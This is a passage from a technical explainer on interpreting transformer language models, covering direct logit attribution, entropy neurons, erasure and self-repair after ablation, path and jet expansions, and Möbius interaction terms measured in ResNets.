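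GPT-2 small becomes very sure of each next token when it reads the second copy of a repeated passage. When Stolfo and colleagues kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%. The neuron seems to work as a hedge that raises the loss slightly when a confident prediction is right and limits the loss when it is wrong.

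Baroni and colleagues found the same neurons in the models without normalisation, still with long output vectors in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. But replacing the neurons' activations with averages now had almost no effect on the loss. The altered models were also overconfident, as would be expected if these neurons could no longer lower confidence, though this can't be the whole explanation. In the control version of GPT-2 small, disabling the top three entropy neurons reduced the entropy to the level of the model without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

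Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) later tested whether these neurons also restrain copying. In *Context Copying Modulation*, they gave models a false statement followed by a prompt to repeat it, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The small model Phi-1.5 answered "English" from memory. After they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with averages, it answered "Japanese".

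Such switches were rare. Disabling the entropy neurons changed 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the false statement nor the model's memory to the false statement, while disabling random neurons changed 0.3%. For answers from memory, the figures were 0.4% and 0.2%. In Phi-1.5, disabling the entropy neurons changed more answers than 99% of the random sets did, but the result was less clear-cut in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than its other neurons, so long output vectors are not a defining trait of entropy neurons.

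A pure change of scale could not have caused all of these switches. Tighidet and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token as the answer. Llama-3-8B's final normalisation adds no shift, so a different divisor rescales all of its logits equally and leaves the same token on top. Since the model's answers still changed, the neurons must write a little in directions that the unembedding reads, and attribution can detect only that small part.

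### Contributions that add up in probability

Freezing the scale makes contributions add up in logits, but not in probabilities, because the softmax is non-linear too. A preprint from June 2026 proposes a decomposition that includes both operations. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, defines a readout $f(h)$ as the probability that the target token would have if the model applied its final normalisation, unembedding and softmax directly to a stream $h$. The method starts from a baseline, the average stream over the positions in the text, and moves in straight lines through the streams recorded after a chosen set of layers until it reaches the last. Each layer receives the integral of the gradient of $f$ along the segment that ends at its stream $h_j$:

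$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{j-1} + t\,(h_j - h_{j-1})\big) \cdot (h_j - h_{j-1})\, dt = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1}).$$

Adding the credits cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is the final probability minus the baseline probability, with nothing frozen.

The right-hand side also shows that the integral adds little. A layer's credit is the probability the logit lens gives after that layer minus the probability it gives after the previous chosen layer, and Nguyen's default procedure just computes these differences. The method therefore shares the logit lens's weakness, which is that intermediate streams in some models do not decode into anything resembling a prediction.

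Another drawback of exactness is that the credits can depend on the order of the components. In the two-component example, the same method gives $a$ a credit of 1.34 and $b$ a credit of −0.34 if $a$ comes first, but gives them 0.55 and 0.45 respectively if $b$ comes first. Both pairs add up to 1. Layers have a natural order that determines which credits to use, but the heads and neurons within a layer do not. IG-Lens assigns credit only to layers.

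The credits also depend on which layers the researcher includes, because each layer's credit covers everything the model did since the previous included layer. In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam, and layer 12 receives 0.96 of the probability of the word "capital". Layer 12 is the earliest layer included, so this figure covers everything the model did up to that point.

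Finally, the method leaves out a layer's influence on later layers. Nguyen acknowledges this and refers readers who want a layer's full causal effect to direct logit attribution, but that leaves out the same influence. Nguyen confirms on a real model that the credits sum correctly, which they must by construction. The preprint also proposes a test that could fail, which checks whether disabling the layer where a prediction supposedly forms lowers the probability more than disabling other layers, but it reports no results.

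## Why removing a component does not cost what it contributed

Removing a component from a running model changes the normalisation scale. It also changes the input to every later head and feed-forward layer, so their outputs change too. The component's total effect is the change in the logit after the model has recomputed all of this.

If we count a drop in the logit as positive, the total effect of setting component $c$ to zero is

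$$\mathrm{TE}(c) = \mathrm{DLA}(c) - \sum_{d} \Delta_d - N,$$

where $\mathrm{DLA}(c)$ is the component's direct contribution, $\Delta_d$ is the change in the contribution of a later component $d$, and $N$ is the change due to the new scale. This is just the logit written as a sum with $c$ present, minus the same sum with $c$ absent. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out, every change in the logits has to arrive through some component's direct contribution. Anything $c$ does by way of other components is therefore in the $\Delta_d$ terms.

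Suppose head A writes to the residual stream, component B reads the stream afterwards, and the scale stays fixed. B could respond to A in several ways:

| What B does | A's contribution | B's contribution with A | B's contribution without A | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses information that A fetched | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Erases part of what A wrote | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
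| Takes over when A is missing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If component B depends on component A for information, removing A lowers the logit by far more than A contributed. With erasure or backup, removing A lowers it by less than A contributed. These two mechanisms are quite different, since the intact model's logit is 0.3 with erasure and 1.0 with backup. But A has the same contribution and the same total effect in both cases, so measuring A alone can't distinguish them.

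### Information that a later head writes out

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice exam questions with the letter A, B, C or D. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads and is hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. The 1B and 7B models of the same family picked the right letter about a quarter of the time, no better than chance, while the 70B model did so 68% of the time.

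For each head and feed-forward layer, they computed the direct contribution to the correct letter's logit minus the average contribution to all four letters, then averaged this difference over 128 prompts. A few components made moderately large contributions, and many made small ones. The top 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive contributions. That sum excludes negative contributions, so the 80% is not a share of the model's actual score.

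Lieberum and colleagues then measured the total effect of each of the 45 components. They replaced the component's output with its output from another question, let the rest of the model recompute, and recorded how much the logit of the other question's answer rose. They found that the total effect tracked the direct contribution "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, though they suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong.

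The total effect of one head, L24 H18, was far larger than its direct contribution. This head attends from the final position to the text of the correct answer and brings back information about which option is right. That information determines which of the four letters later heads attend to and copy to the output. One of these later heads, L40 H62, has the largest direct contribution in the model, but it depends on L24 H18 and similar heads to find the right letter.

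L24 H18 was in this experiment only because its direct contribution was also large enough to make the top 45. The experiment would have missed a head that worked entirely through other heads. To find more of the circuit, Lieberum and colleagues had to work backwards from the output heads, and they found a large set of feed-forward layers that process the letters A to D where they appear in the question. These layers write at earlier positions, so their direct contribution to the answer's logit is zero.

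Replacing the outputs of all 45 components at once recovered most of the model's accuracy on the other question. But the replacement outputs came from a complete run on that question, so they already contained the results of what the earlier layers had computed. The experiment therefore shows that the answer reaches the logits mostly through these 45 components, but not that they can compute it without the rest of the model.

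McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole layers of a 7B Chinchilla model completing factual statements. Removing an early layer had a large total effect, although early layers contributed almost nothing directly. The last few layers had only direct effects, since little comes after them.

### Erasure

A model's neurons and head outputs far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they share. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components might free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case of this in a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023).

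To track how much of a head's output $b$ remains in the stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the median ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head, and together cancelled about 91% of its output.

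Two heads could produce opposite outputs because both respond to the same earlier input, so opposite outputs don't prove that one head is erasing the other. Janiak and colleagues tested this by subtracting the first-layer head's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, while leaving the stream itself and the six heads' attention patterns unchanged. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so the six heads must have been reading the earlier head's output and writing back its negative.

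In an attribution, this shows up as large contributions of opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues measured contributions to the margin between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. They compared the first-layer head's contribution with the contribution from the part of the six heads' output that depended on that head. The two had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

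Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which attribution would be misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and attribution assigns a substantial part of this difference to the first-layer head. But when they fed that head unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed. The same was true on three other prompts with different answers. Other heads with high contributions on these prompts no longer made them when given unrelated text.

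The first-layer head therefore pushes towards "bottom" regardless of the prompt, and later heads remove much of that push. Because the push is constant, it can't be how the model identifies "bottom" as the right answer here. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which would cancel such a push.

This was one head in one very small model, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a 2026 preprint by Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, found something similar on a much larger scale. It compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between their outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and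 −1 means exactly opposite ones. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

They also tested whether the second layer was responding to the first. When they doubled the first layer's output in the second layer's input, the second layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the opposition disappeared, and in some early layers the second layer even wrote in the direction of the missing output. The correction was selective. Along the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, the second layer tended either to cancel a change completely or to amplify it by about half.

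Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors, not contributions to a logit, so we don't know how much of a typical attribution cancels in this way. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Much circuit research has used GPT-2, so that research may overstate how well early contributions survive in newer models.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered backup behaviour while studying the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the circuit's name-mover heads, some later heads, which they called backup name movers, began copying the right name to the output. They suspected that dropout was responsible, since it randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a general explanation.

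Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, even when nothing has been removed from the model. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which amounts to deleting all the layers in between, the backup heads started copying the name. The heads evidently can do the task from the same information, but something the intervening layers write normally stops them.

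McGrath and colleagues measured how much of a loss such responses offset. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then recalculated the contribution of every later layer. A later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. After removals at the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for much of the recovery after early removals, while feed-forward layers accounted for nearly all of it after a removal at layer 23 of 32.

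Rushing and Nanda studied single heads rather than whole layers, and general text rather than factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own contribution. If removing a head that contributes 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In every model they tested, self-repair made up for part of the loss of many later-layer heads on average. The amount varied widely from token to token, from almost none to so much that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

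Some of the repair came from a few feed-forward neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Such neurons had often been lowering the right answer's logit and lowered it less once the head was removed, as with erasure in the table above. Different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive in more than 16% of cases.

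Removing a head usually makes the normalisation scale smaller. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this change alone makes up for about 30% of the head's direct contribution. They consider the estimate rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

A 2026 preprint splits the repair exactly. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, disabled the heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to the margin on indirect-object sentences. They separated out copy-suppression heads, which attend to a name the model is already predicting and lower its logit. With the ten highest-ranked heads set to zero, the model recovered 0.97 logits:

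| Source of the repair | Logits recovered |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads lower the right name less | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers | 0.51 |
| Normalisation | 0.14 |

The amount recovered depends strongly on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads whose contributions totalled 0.5 logits. The 410M model recovered about 0.55, so its margin ended up slightly higher than before. The 12B model recovered only about 0.12. Much of the difference came from copy suppression, which normally lowers the margin by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so removing the heads can release less suppression in the larger model.

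Self-repair also decreased with model size in a second family, OPT. But this trend was measured on only one task, and McGrath and colleagues got their 70% from a 7B model, using different prompts and removing whole layers. There doesn't seem to be a typical amount of self-repair that could serve as a correction factor.

### Removing many small components

Oskin tested how well attribution predicts the effect of removing several components at once. He used his own GPT-2-style model and treated each neuron and attention channel as a component. If the other components' outputs stayed the same, removing a set would lower the target token's logit by the sum of the set's contributions. The actual drop was 42% of that sum for the top 4 components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64.

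Recovering half the logit often wasn't enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the top 128 components changed the model's answer in nearly every case, while removing the same number at random changed it at most 5% of the time. The effect was also fairly specific to the target token. Removing the top 16 components lowered the target's logit by about five times the average change in other tokens' logits. When Oskin instead chose the 16 components by the absolute size of their contributions, the ratio was about three, because this ranking also includes components that contributed negatively to the target's logit.

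Oskin attributes the missing half to self-repair by the remaining components. But his percentages are for raw logits, so they also include the effect of normalisation. The target's logit in this model was typically 12.3, so a normalisation scale 5% smaller would raise it by about 0.65 even if no component responded.

This problem makes the raw measurement useless in the released GPT-2. The ratio of actual to predicted loss was negative, as if removing the components that contributed most to the answer had raised its logit. The margin is less affected. Raw logits were more reliable in Oskin's model, but the size of a drop still depended on the scale, so "about half" is best read as the combined effect of self-repair and rescaling.

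### Does attribution overstate, or does ablation understate?

When ablating a component changes the model's output half as much as attribution predicted, attribution may overstate the component's importance, or ablation may understate it because the model compensates for the loss.

Erasure favours the first reading. In the toy example, A wrote 1.0 and B removed 0.7 of it in the intact model, so only 0.3 reached the output. The ablation result of 0.3 therefore fairly describes how much the model gained from A. Backup favours the second reading, because the intact model got the full 1.0 from A, and B contributed its 0.7 only after A was removed.

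So it matters whether the compensating components were already working against the removed one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue in a recent preprint that they were. They studied how four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and measured how later components responded. Most responses fitted a straight line,

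$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the later component's contribution to the verdict and $\lambda$ is the strength of the original signal, from 1 in the intact model to −1 when fully reversed. A backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, meaning that they gave the verdict more support as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

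This is good evidence against a switch, but a straight line doesn't show that a component worked against the signal beforehand. The toy backup's contribution could also rise in a straight line, from 0.0 to 0.7 as A fades, without the backup ever having lowered the logit. Ahmad and colleagues do show that at least one component in each of the four intact models lowered the margin. They selected components that write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

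The results from Gupta and colleagues suggest a mixture of new support and reduced opposition. In GPT-2 XL, about a third of the repair came from copy-suppression heads that were already lowering the right name's logit and then lowered it less. The 0.51 logits from all other components is a net figure, so it could include both new support and further reductions in opposition.

A third possibility, which Rushing and Nanda raise themselves, is that self-repair is partly an artefact of putting the model into a state it would never reach on real text. The rescaling after a removal does look like a side effect. But Ahmad and colleagues saw compensation while keeping activations within their natural range, and attributed at most 4.5% of the part they checked to normalisation. Gupta and colleagues saw it without removing any heads, when they stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low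 precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair is often tolerable when the goal is to find circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head will still stand out if ablation shows only half of its effect. Borderline components are easier to miss, and ablation can't reveal a component whose loss is completely repaired.

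Removing B as well as A can help distinguish the mechanisms. In the toy erasure case, removing B alone raises the logit by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3, the same as removing A alone. In the backup case, removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by the full 1.0. Someone who tested only one component at a time would conclude that the backup doesn't matter.

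## Summing paths and circuits instead of single components

Backup and erasure depend on how two components interact, so a list of each component's contribution can't describe them. An alternative is to assign credit to combinations of components. The simplest is a path, a route from the input to the logits that passes through some blocks and skips the others.

### Paths through a linear network

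The path view comes from research on image classifiers, by Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. It is exact for a linear network, where each block multiplies the stream by a matrix and adds the result back. With two blocks, the stream ends at

$$x_2 = (I + A_2)(I + A_1)\,x_0 = x_0 + A_1x_0 + A_2x_0 + A_2A_1x_0.$$

The four terms correspond to four paths: skip both blocks, use only the first, use only the second, or use both. Each extra block doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can either pass through the new block or skip it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write the logits of a linear network with $L$ blocks as a sum of $2^L$ terms,

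$$z = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,L\}} W_U \Big(\prod_{j \in S} A_j\Big) x_0,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and the matrices act in order of depth. If the 24 layers of GPT-2 small were linear, they would make 16,777,216 paths.

In a simple example, the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Block 1 adds twice what it reads and block 2 adds three times what it reads, so the stream goes from 1 to 3 to 12. Direct attribution splits the 12 into 1 from the input, 2 from block 1 and 9 from block 2. The path sum, $1 + 2 + 3 + 6$, also splits block 2's 9 into 3 that came straight from the input and 6 that came through block 1. Block 1 therefore contributes to 8 of the 12, although its direct contribution is only 2.

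### Where non-linear blocks break the sum

If the blocks apply non-linear functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, the stream ends at

$$x_2 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\big).$$

The last term generally differs from $f_2(x_0) + f_2(f_1(x_0))$, so it has no natural division into a part from the input and a part from block 1. For example, a neuron might output the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and zero otherwise. If components A and B each contribute 2 to its input, the neuron outputs 1, but with only A or only B it outputs zero.

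Veit and colleagues knew that the terms of a real network are nested in this way, but argued from experiments that its paths still behave like an ensemble, a group of models that contribute fairly independently. Deleting any single block from a trained residual network with 54 blocks had no noticeable effect, except for a few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the residual network left only one path in 1,024, but its error rate was still around 20%.

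These results show that the network tolerates losing most of its paths, but not that the logits are the sum of separate contributions from each path.

### Holding the non-linearities fixed

One way to recover a sum is to run the model once, record its attention patterns, neuron gates and normalisation scales, and treat them as constants. The rest of the computation is linear, so contributions can be traced through earlier layers as well as the last one. Logit prisms, a 2024 method, and attribution graphs over learned features both work this way. Direct logit attribution treats the final normalisation scale as a constant, and these methods extend that approach to the whole network.

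*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces contributions forward through the model. The researcher splits the stream into parts, for example one per prompt token, and carries each part through the layers separately. Normalisation divides every part by the recorded scale, and attention mixes the parts using the recorded weights. The researcher then shares each neuron's recorded output among the parts that supplied its input. At the end, the parts add up exactly to the model's logit.

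Fixing a neuron's output doesn't determine how to share it. Suppose a neuron receives $+3$ from one component and $-1$ from another, and outputs 2. Hong and colleagues compared three rules:

| Rule for sharing the output | Credit to the component that supplied +3 | Credit to the component that supplied −1 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the inputs | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Subtract the smallest input first, then share in proportion | 2.00 | 0.00 |
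| Softmax of the inputs | 1.96 | 0.04 |

DePass uses the softmax rule, which gives a little credit for the neuron's firing even to the component that inhibited it. If twenty more components each had an input of zero, they would together get almost half the credit, because the exponential of zero is one.

Even so, the softmax rule worked best in practice. When Hong and colleagues masked the 10% of prompt tokens with the most credit under each rule, the probability of the right answer in Llama-2-7B fell by 81% for the softmax rule, 65% for the second rule and 59% for the proportional rule. All three sums are exact, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

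A more serious limitation is that DePass holds attention patterns fixed. In the indirect-object circuit, it therefore gives the S-inhibition heads no credit for influencing where the name-mover heads attend.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat's preprint *Every Component is a Lookup* (May 2026) also traces credit through the computation of the attention pattern. Their method, UNPACK, works backwards from the logit. A head scores each position it might attend to by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that position. The whole score can be credited to the components that formed the key, if the query is held fixed, or to those that formed the query, if the key is held fixed. Giving both full credit would count the score twice, so UNPACK's best variants split the credit equally among the query, key and value vectors.

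Dividing credit in proportion to contributions also becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute $+5$ and $-4.9$, one unit of credit is split into $+50$ and $-49$, because each contribution is divided by their sum of $0.1$. UNPACK prevents this by keeping the denominator from getting too small, so the shares only approximately add up to the original credit.

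The choice of rules has a large effect. Across six variants of UNPACK tested on 100 indirect-object prompts, the correct name received more credit than any other token in 1% to 97% of cases, depending on the variant. Part of this spread comes from credit that collects on the start-of-text token. Excluding that token narrowed the range to 38% to 99%, and the lower figures all came from variants that traced only keys.

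The best variant also recovered three known links in GPT-2 small's circuit. For example, an S-inhibition head was typically the strongest earlier head feeding the name movers' queries. But Chen, van Stein and Plaat looked for each link in the pathway where Wang and colleagues had already found it. Without such a filter, feed-forward layers and early heads can get large scores simply because so many paths run through them. Chen and colleagues did not test UNPACK on any other task.

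The preprint *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) carries the readout direction backwards instead. In the linear example above, one unit added to the stream just before block 2 raises the final value by 4, of which 1 comes directly and 3 through block 2. One unit added before block 1 raises it by $4 + 2 \times 4 = 12$. A component's score is its output times the effect of one unit added at that point, so a single backward pass scores every component.

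These scores overlap. The input scores 12, block 1 scores 8 and block 2 scores 9. They add up to 29, although the logit is 12, because the path through both blocks counts three times. Only scores taken at the same depth add up to the logit. After block 1, for instance, the input's part of the stream contributes 4 and block 1's part contributes 8.

In a real transformer, Jantsch and colleagues also have to choose how much weight to give the query, key and value pathways, and they approximate the softmax inside attention, which they acknowledge means the scores no longer add up exactly. Yet their method identified important prompt tokens better than DePass. They kept only the highest-scoring tokens, blanked the rest, and measured how much of the right answer's probability remained in Llama-3.1-8B. Their method scored 34 against 25 for DePass on factual statements, 93 against 78 on reading comprehension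 and 100 against 70 on film reviews. The two methods differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but an exact total evidently doesn't guarantee a better attribution.

| Method | Values taken from the recorded run | Further choices | Does the sum match the logit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePass | Attention patterns, neuron outputs, scales | How to share each neuron's output | Exactly |
| UNPACK | Attention patterns, neuron outputs, scales | Weights for queries, keys and values; sharing rules; floor on the denominator | Approximately |
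| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Attention patterns, neuron gates, scales | Weights for pathways; approximation of the softmax | Not exactly |

Like direct logit attribution, all three describe only the recorded run.

### Jet expansions and their remainder

Another approach keeps the non-linear functions and adds correction terms. Chen, Xu and colleagues do this with jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off after a chosen number of terms. A Taylor expansion estimates a function at one point from its value and derivatives at another point, called the centre. For block 2, the centres are the input $x_0$ and block 1's output $x_1 = f_1(x_0)$, which gives

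$$f_2(x_0 + x_1) = w_1\, J^k f_2(x_0) + w_2\, J^k f_2(x_1) + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $J^k f_2(x_0)$ is the estimate from centre $x_0$ using derivatives up to order $k$, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to one. With $k = 0$, the combined estimate is a weighted average of block 2's output on $x_0$ alone and its output on $x_1$ alone. Repeating the step for later blocks and the final normalisation gives one term per path, as in the linear case, plus a remainder.

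The logit lens is the simplest example. It uses order zero and a single centre, the residual stream after some middle layer, so everything the later layers contribute ends up in the remainder.

Including the remainder makes the equation exact, but the remainder can be large. The neuron that fires above 3 is an extreme case. At an input of 2, its output and all its derivatives are zero, so expansions of any order around A's input or B's input predict zero, and the remainder contains the entire actual output of 1. The theory assumes smooth functions, which this neuron isn't, but Chen, Xu and colleagues warn that the remainder need not vanish for smooth functions either. They recommend treating jet expansions as ways to rewrite a network, not as approximations to it.

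Researchers can also choose the weights freely, either fixing them in advance or tuning them to make the remainder small on a particular input. Different weights give different credits to the paths, and each set of credits is exact once its own remainder is added.

### Interaction terms

The Möbius expansion needs no derivatives and leaves no remainder. It requires running the model with every possible subset of its components switched on. Let $v(S)$ be the logit when only the components in $S$ are on. For two components, the interaction term is

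$$\Delta_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is what the pair adds beyond the sum of their separate effects. These are the basic cases, with a logit of zero when both are off:

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Backup: either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Joint need: neither works alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

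In the last two cases the full logit is 1, but testing A and B one at a time gives a total that is too low in one case and too high in the other. Removing each separately from the full model lowers the logit by a total of 0 in the backup case and 2 in the joint-need case. Switching each on separately raises it by a total of 2 in the backup case and 0 in the joint-need case.

For larger sets, the interaction term subtracts everything that smaller subsets already account for:

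$$\Delta_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad v(\text{all}) = \sum_{S} \Delta_S.$$

In the linear example, the output is 1 with both blocks off, 3 with only block 1, 4 with only block 2 and 12 with both. The terms of the Möbius expansion are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the same as the values of the four paths. The expansion therefore extends the path sum to networks that aren't linear.

The equation on the right holds for any function. Each partial network's output is added as often as it is subtracted, so only the full network's output remains. As with direct logit attribution, an exact reconstruction shows only that the arithmetic was done correctly.

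### Every subset of two image networks

Calculating every interaction term is feasible only when there are few components. Yan, Chen and colleagues did it for two image classifiers in *Do ResNets Route?* (preprint, October 2026). Not counting the baseline with all blocks off, ResNet-18 has 255 interaction terms from its 8 residual blocks, and ResNet-34 has 65,535 from its 16. The researchers ran every subset of blocks on 10,000 images for ResNet-18 and 1,000 for ResNet-34.

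The first check was whether the sum or average of the partial networks' outputs matched the full network's logits. The relative error is the length of the difference between the two logit vectors, divided by the length of the full network's vector.

| Reconstruction | Relative error, ResNet-18 | Relative error, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all partial networks | 79.2 | 18,852 |
| Average of all partial networks | 0.98 | 0.91 |
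| Sum of all interaction terms | 0.00000085 | 0 |

A vector of zeros would have an error of 1, so the average is barely better than no reconstruction. Its top class matched the full network's for 0.6% of images in ResNet-18 and 2.5% in ResNet-34. Partial networks overlap, so a plain sum counts the same paths repeatedly. Even in the linear example, the four outputs sum to 20 and average 5, when the right answer is 12. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the blocks interact in complicated ways.

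To measure the sizes of the interaction terms, Yan and colleagues squared each one and added up the squares by order, the number of blocks in the term. They call these sums energy. For the logit of the predicted class in ResNet-18, terms with four to six blocks accounted for 72% of the energy, and terms with one to three blocks accounted for 14%. In ResNet-34, terms with eight to twelve blocks accounted for 79%, and terms with one to three accounted for about 0.1%.

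Medium-sized subsets are the most numerous, which explains some of this pattern. But the average energy per term also rose with order. In ResNet-18, the one term involving all eight blocks had 32 times the energy of the average single-block term.

Energy is not a share of the logit, because large terms can cancel. Yan and colleagues showed how much this matters by keeping only the largest terms for each image:

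| Network | Terms kept | Energy captured | Relative error | Same class as full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 14.5% | 4.00 | 0.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 43.5% | 4.08 | 0.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 93.6% | 1.77 | 30.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 99.7% | 0.29 | 87.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 66 | 2.2% | 44.1 | 0.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 656 | 14.0% | 76.2 | 0.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 16,384 | 88.1% | 35.6 | 0.2% |
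| ResNet-34 | 32,768 | 97.9% | 13.9 | 0.6% |

In ResNet-34, the error rose from 44 to 76 as the number of terms increased tenfold. A reconstruction with half of all terms and 98% of the energy was still far worse than a vector of zeros. Reaching an error of 10% took 99.5% of the terms on average. Leaving out only the term that involves all 16 blocks gave an error of 6.9.

### Why the error need not fall as circuits grow

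Large high-order terms can come from a simple mechanism. If any one of eight interchangeable components is enough to produce a logit of 1, each single-component term is $+1$, each pair is $-1$, each triple is $+1$, and so on. Adding the terms one order at a time gives running totals of 8, −20, 36, −34, 22, −6, 2 and 1. All 255 terms have the same magnitude, and the total is far from 1 until nearly the end, although one sentence can describe the mechanism completely.

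This example also shows how a network can have huge interaction terms and still work after losing a block, as Veit and colleagues found. Removing one of the eight components changes nothing, because the 128 terms that include it sum to zero. If we start from the full network and count removals, the expansion has only one interaction term, a loss of 1 when all eight components are gone. So the number of interactions depends on the starting point, and Yan and colleagues started from a network with every block off.

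The error can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of the omitted terms, and this limit falls with every term added. But the actual error can rise if the added term had been cancelling out other omitted terms. The error is guaranteed to fall at every step only in special cases, such as when all the remaining terms have the same sign.

Running a circuit by itself is different again, because its output includes every interaction among its members. Adding component $c$ to circuit $S$ changes the logit by

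$$v(S \cup \{c\}) - v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} \Delta_{T \cup \{c\}}.$$

An eleventh component adds 1,024 terms to the sum, for its own effect and its interactions with every combination of the other ten. A backup component adds nothing if the circuit already contains the component it backs up. If two components only work together, adding the first has no effect, and adding the second appears to produce the whole effect. The scores of two separately discovered circuits don't add up to the score of the combined circuit, because the combined circuit also includes interactions between the two.

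It is hard to tell how far the ResNet results apply to language models. The ResNets apply a non-linear function to the entire stream after each block, whereas a GPT-2 block only adds to the stream. But they have no attention, which makes some effects depend on components jointly, such as S-inhibition heads and name movers. Yan and colleagues also used zero ablation, and mean ablation would give different terms.

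The order of the interactions also depends on the size of each block's output. Yan and colleagues prove, for smooth networks, that scaling every block's output by a small factor $\lambda$ shrinks a term with $k$ blocks roughly in proportion to $\lambda^k$ or faster. Language models whose layers make only small changes to the stream might therefore have mostly low-order interactions. The effect was weak at moderate scales in ResNet-18, where halving every block's output lowered the average order only from 5.0 to 4.3 and changed 95% of the predictions.

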